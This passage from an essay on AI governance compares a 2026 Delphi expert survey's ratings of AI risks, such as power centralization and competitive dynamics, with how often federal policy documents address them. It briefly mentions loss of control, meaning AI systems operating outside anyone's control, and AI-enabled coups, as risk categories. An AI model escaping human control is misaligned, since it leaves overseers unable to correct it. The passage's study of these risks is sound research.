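The second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times without meeting. The experts gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw everyone else's answers, with the names removed, and could revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the group, and repeated rounds help separate real disagreement from misread questions. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

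For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. For example, an expert might put 5 points on negligible harm, 10 on minor, 30 on substantial, 40 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. The mean severity would then be 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5, and the probability of catastrophe would be 15 per cent. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

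The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
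| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

These are four of the five risks with the highest mean severity. Experts rated competitive dynamics and power centralization almost equally, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their probabilities of catastrophe (12.0 to 21.6 per cent and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent) overlap almost completely. In the federal documents, however, competitive dynamics has about twelve times as many mentions as power centralization, and 41 detailed treatments to one. Lower expert ratings therefore do not explain the neglect of power centralization in these documents. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in either 112 or 160 documents. The count is uncertain because an appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps the descriptions of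 this risk and of fraud.

Hung and colleagues made a different comparison instead, using another part of the survey, in which experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. They rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A sector with the top rating that appears in 30 per cent of the documents has a gap of 0.7. Finance had the largest gap overall. Since few policy documents deal with every sector, almost any vulnerable sector will have a gap, and Hung and colleagues treat the results only as a ranking. Their method can show that banks receive less attention than public agencies, but it cannot detect a loss that falls on citizens in general.

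### How far to trust the ratings

The probabilities look very high, partly because the survey counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and that is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that annually. An expert could therefore have rated power centralization as catastrophic because of the money involved, without expecting anyone to lose political influence. The survey's definition of the risk makes this reading more likely, since it combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits.

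Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, though differences as small as that between 3.49 and 3.47 are not meaningful.

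The ranking has a weakness, because experts rated only risks in fields where they claimed expertise, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. Of the 272 experts, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 80 in power centralization. Another question asked all 272 to choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Power centralization came second with 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8 per cent, so concern about it was not confined to the people who work on it. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

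The five-year horizon probably lowers the ratings for the rest of the influence strand, because gradual disempowerment could take decades. A low rating for loss of human agency by 2030 would be weak evidence about the risk by 2050. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their severity levels are easier to picture for attacks than for slow social change.

### Are races easier to fix than concentrated power?

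With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 per cent, while the probability from power centralization falls by about two fifths, from 18.0 to 11 per cent. This difference could partly justify the priorities of governance researchers, since it makes sense to work where effort achieves more. One could equally conclude that power centralization needs more research because it is harder to mitigate.

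Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others: experts may think those risks are more tractable, work to reduce them may already be under way, or they may have started higher and so had more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. The third does not explain the difference between this pair, because power centralization started slightly higher and fell less. But the two groups of raters also differed, and the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so each expert could imagine different policies.

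The mitigation scenario is also hard to apply to a race. Experts had to assume that organisations and governments make an effort, but the difficulty in a race, as in the models described earlier, is getting rivals to make that effort at the same time. An expert who pictured every developer and government acting together was assuming that much of the problem had been solved. The fall to 7 per cent may therefore show how much safer experts think the world would be if rivals cooperated, not how likely rivals are to cooperate.

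The same assumption helps less against concentrated power, because those who would have to act may gain from it. One expert wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Others pointed to economies of scale in computing and to the political power that commercial success brings. Saeri and colleagues cite the gradual disempowerment argument here and conclude that such problems are matters for competition policy, labour protection and governance arrangements, and that developers' safety teams cannot solve them with technical safeguards.

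In 2020, some safety researchers expected much the same division of labour, and the panel's answers about responsibility partly support that expectation. For nearly all the risks, experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but only minimally or moderately responsible. If governments share the main responsibility for concentrated power, one detailed federal document on it in six years is very little.

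### What published lists of risks include

The 24 risks in both studies come from a review of earlier lists, so they reflect what other authors thought worth naming. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for papers and reports that classify AI risks across many sectors. Coefficient Giving, which under its former name was GovAI's main early funder, paid for the work. The March 2026 edition held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including work by Critch, Kilian and Maas.

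The average list covers only 8 of the 24 risks, and the broadest covers 20. More than three quarters of the lists include some social, economic or environmental harm, so they often pass the test of naming a problem in this area. But the category includes power centralization, arms races and data centres' electricity use, and a list that mentions only electricity counts as covering it. Multi-agent risks appear in 7 per cent of the lists, or about five of them. Because a bill usually doesn't aim for the breadth of a risk list, federal documents would score lower on most risks even if their authors had the same concerns.

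Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is an expected result. The most common combination, with 18 per cent of the risks, was a person acting deliberately after an AI system's release. The next, with 14 per cent, was an AI system causing unintended harm after release. These correspond roughly to misuse and accident, the categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called incomplete in 2019. About a fifth of the risks had no clear human or AI cause, or arose from an interaction between the two. Much structural risk would fall into this group, which the scheme labels "other". Slattery and colleagues observe that the original lists rarely explained interactions between people and AI systems, and accept that their own scheme simplifies them.

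The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts and backed by some 30 governments, makes two parts of the influence strand more prominent. Its summary lists labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as "systemic risks", using the term more broadly than European law does. It predicts that AI will automate many cognitive tasks but notes that economists disagree about the results. Some expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages.

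The summary describes the risk to autonomy as a concern that AI may affect people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. This applies more to a person who relies too much on a chatbot than to a well-informed voter whose government no longer needs her. The summary treats loss of control separately, as a malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. A government that used obedient AI systems to ignore its citizens would not fit that definition either, because the government would still control the systems.

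### From research to policy documents

Policy documents are poor evidence of what researchers studied. Researchers can work on a subject for years before any legislator addresses it, and a legislator can write about jobs or China without having read any governance research. The repository is also limited as evidence, because Slattery and colleagues excluded works about a single category of risk. Even an influential paper would be excluded if it were solely about coups or gradual disempowerment.

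The survey provides slight evidence that expertise and policy attention differ. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, nearly twice as many as in competitive dynamics, yet federal documents mention competitive dynamics about four times as often. The experts reported their own expertise, and someone who studies overreliance on chatbots could claim expertise in loss of human agency without knowing anything about political power. The figure of 127 is therefore compatible with the estimate that only a few dozen people work on extreme concentration of power.

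The main papers on gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups appeared in 2025, and the documents that Hung and colleagues counted end in January 2026. Most of the writers of those documents could not have used this research, so the low counts do not show that officials considered it and rejected it. The counts are more useful as a baseline for later documents. If somebody scored the federal documents of 2026 and 2027 in the same way, a rise from 21 mentions of power centralization, and especially from one detailed treatment, would be an early sign that the newer research was reaching policy.
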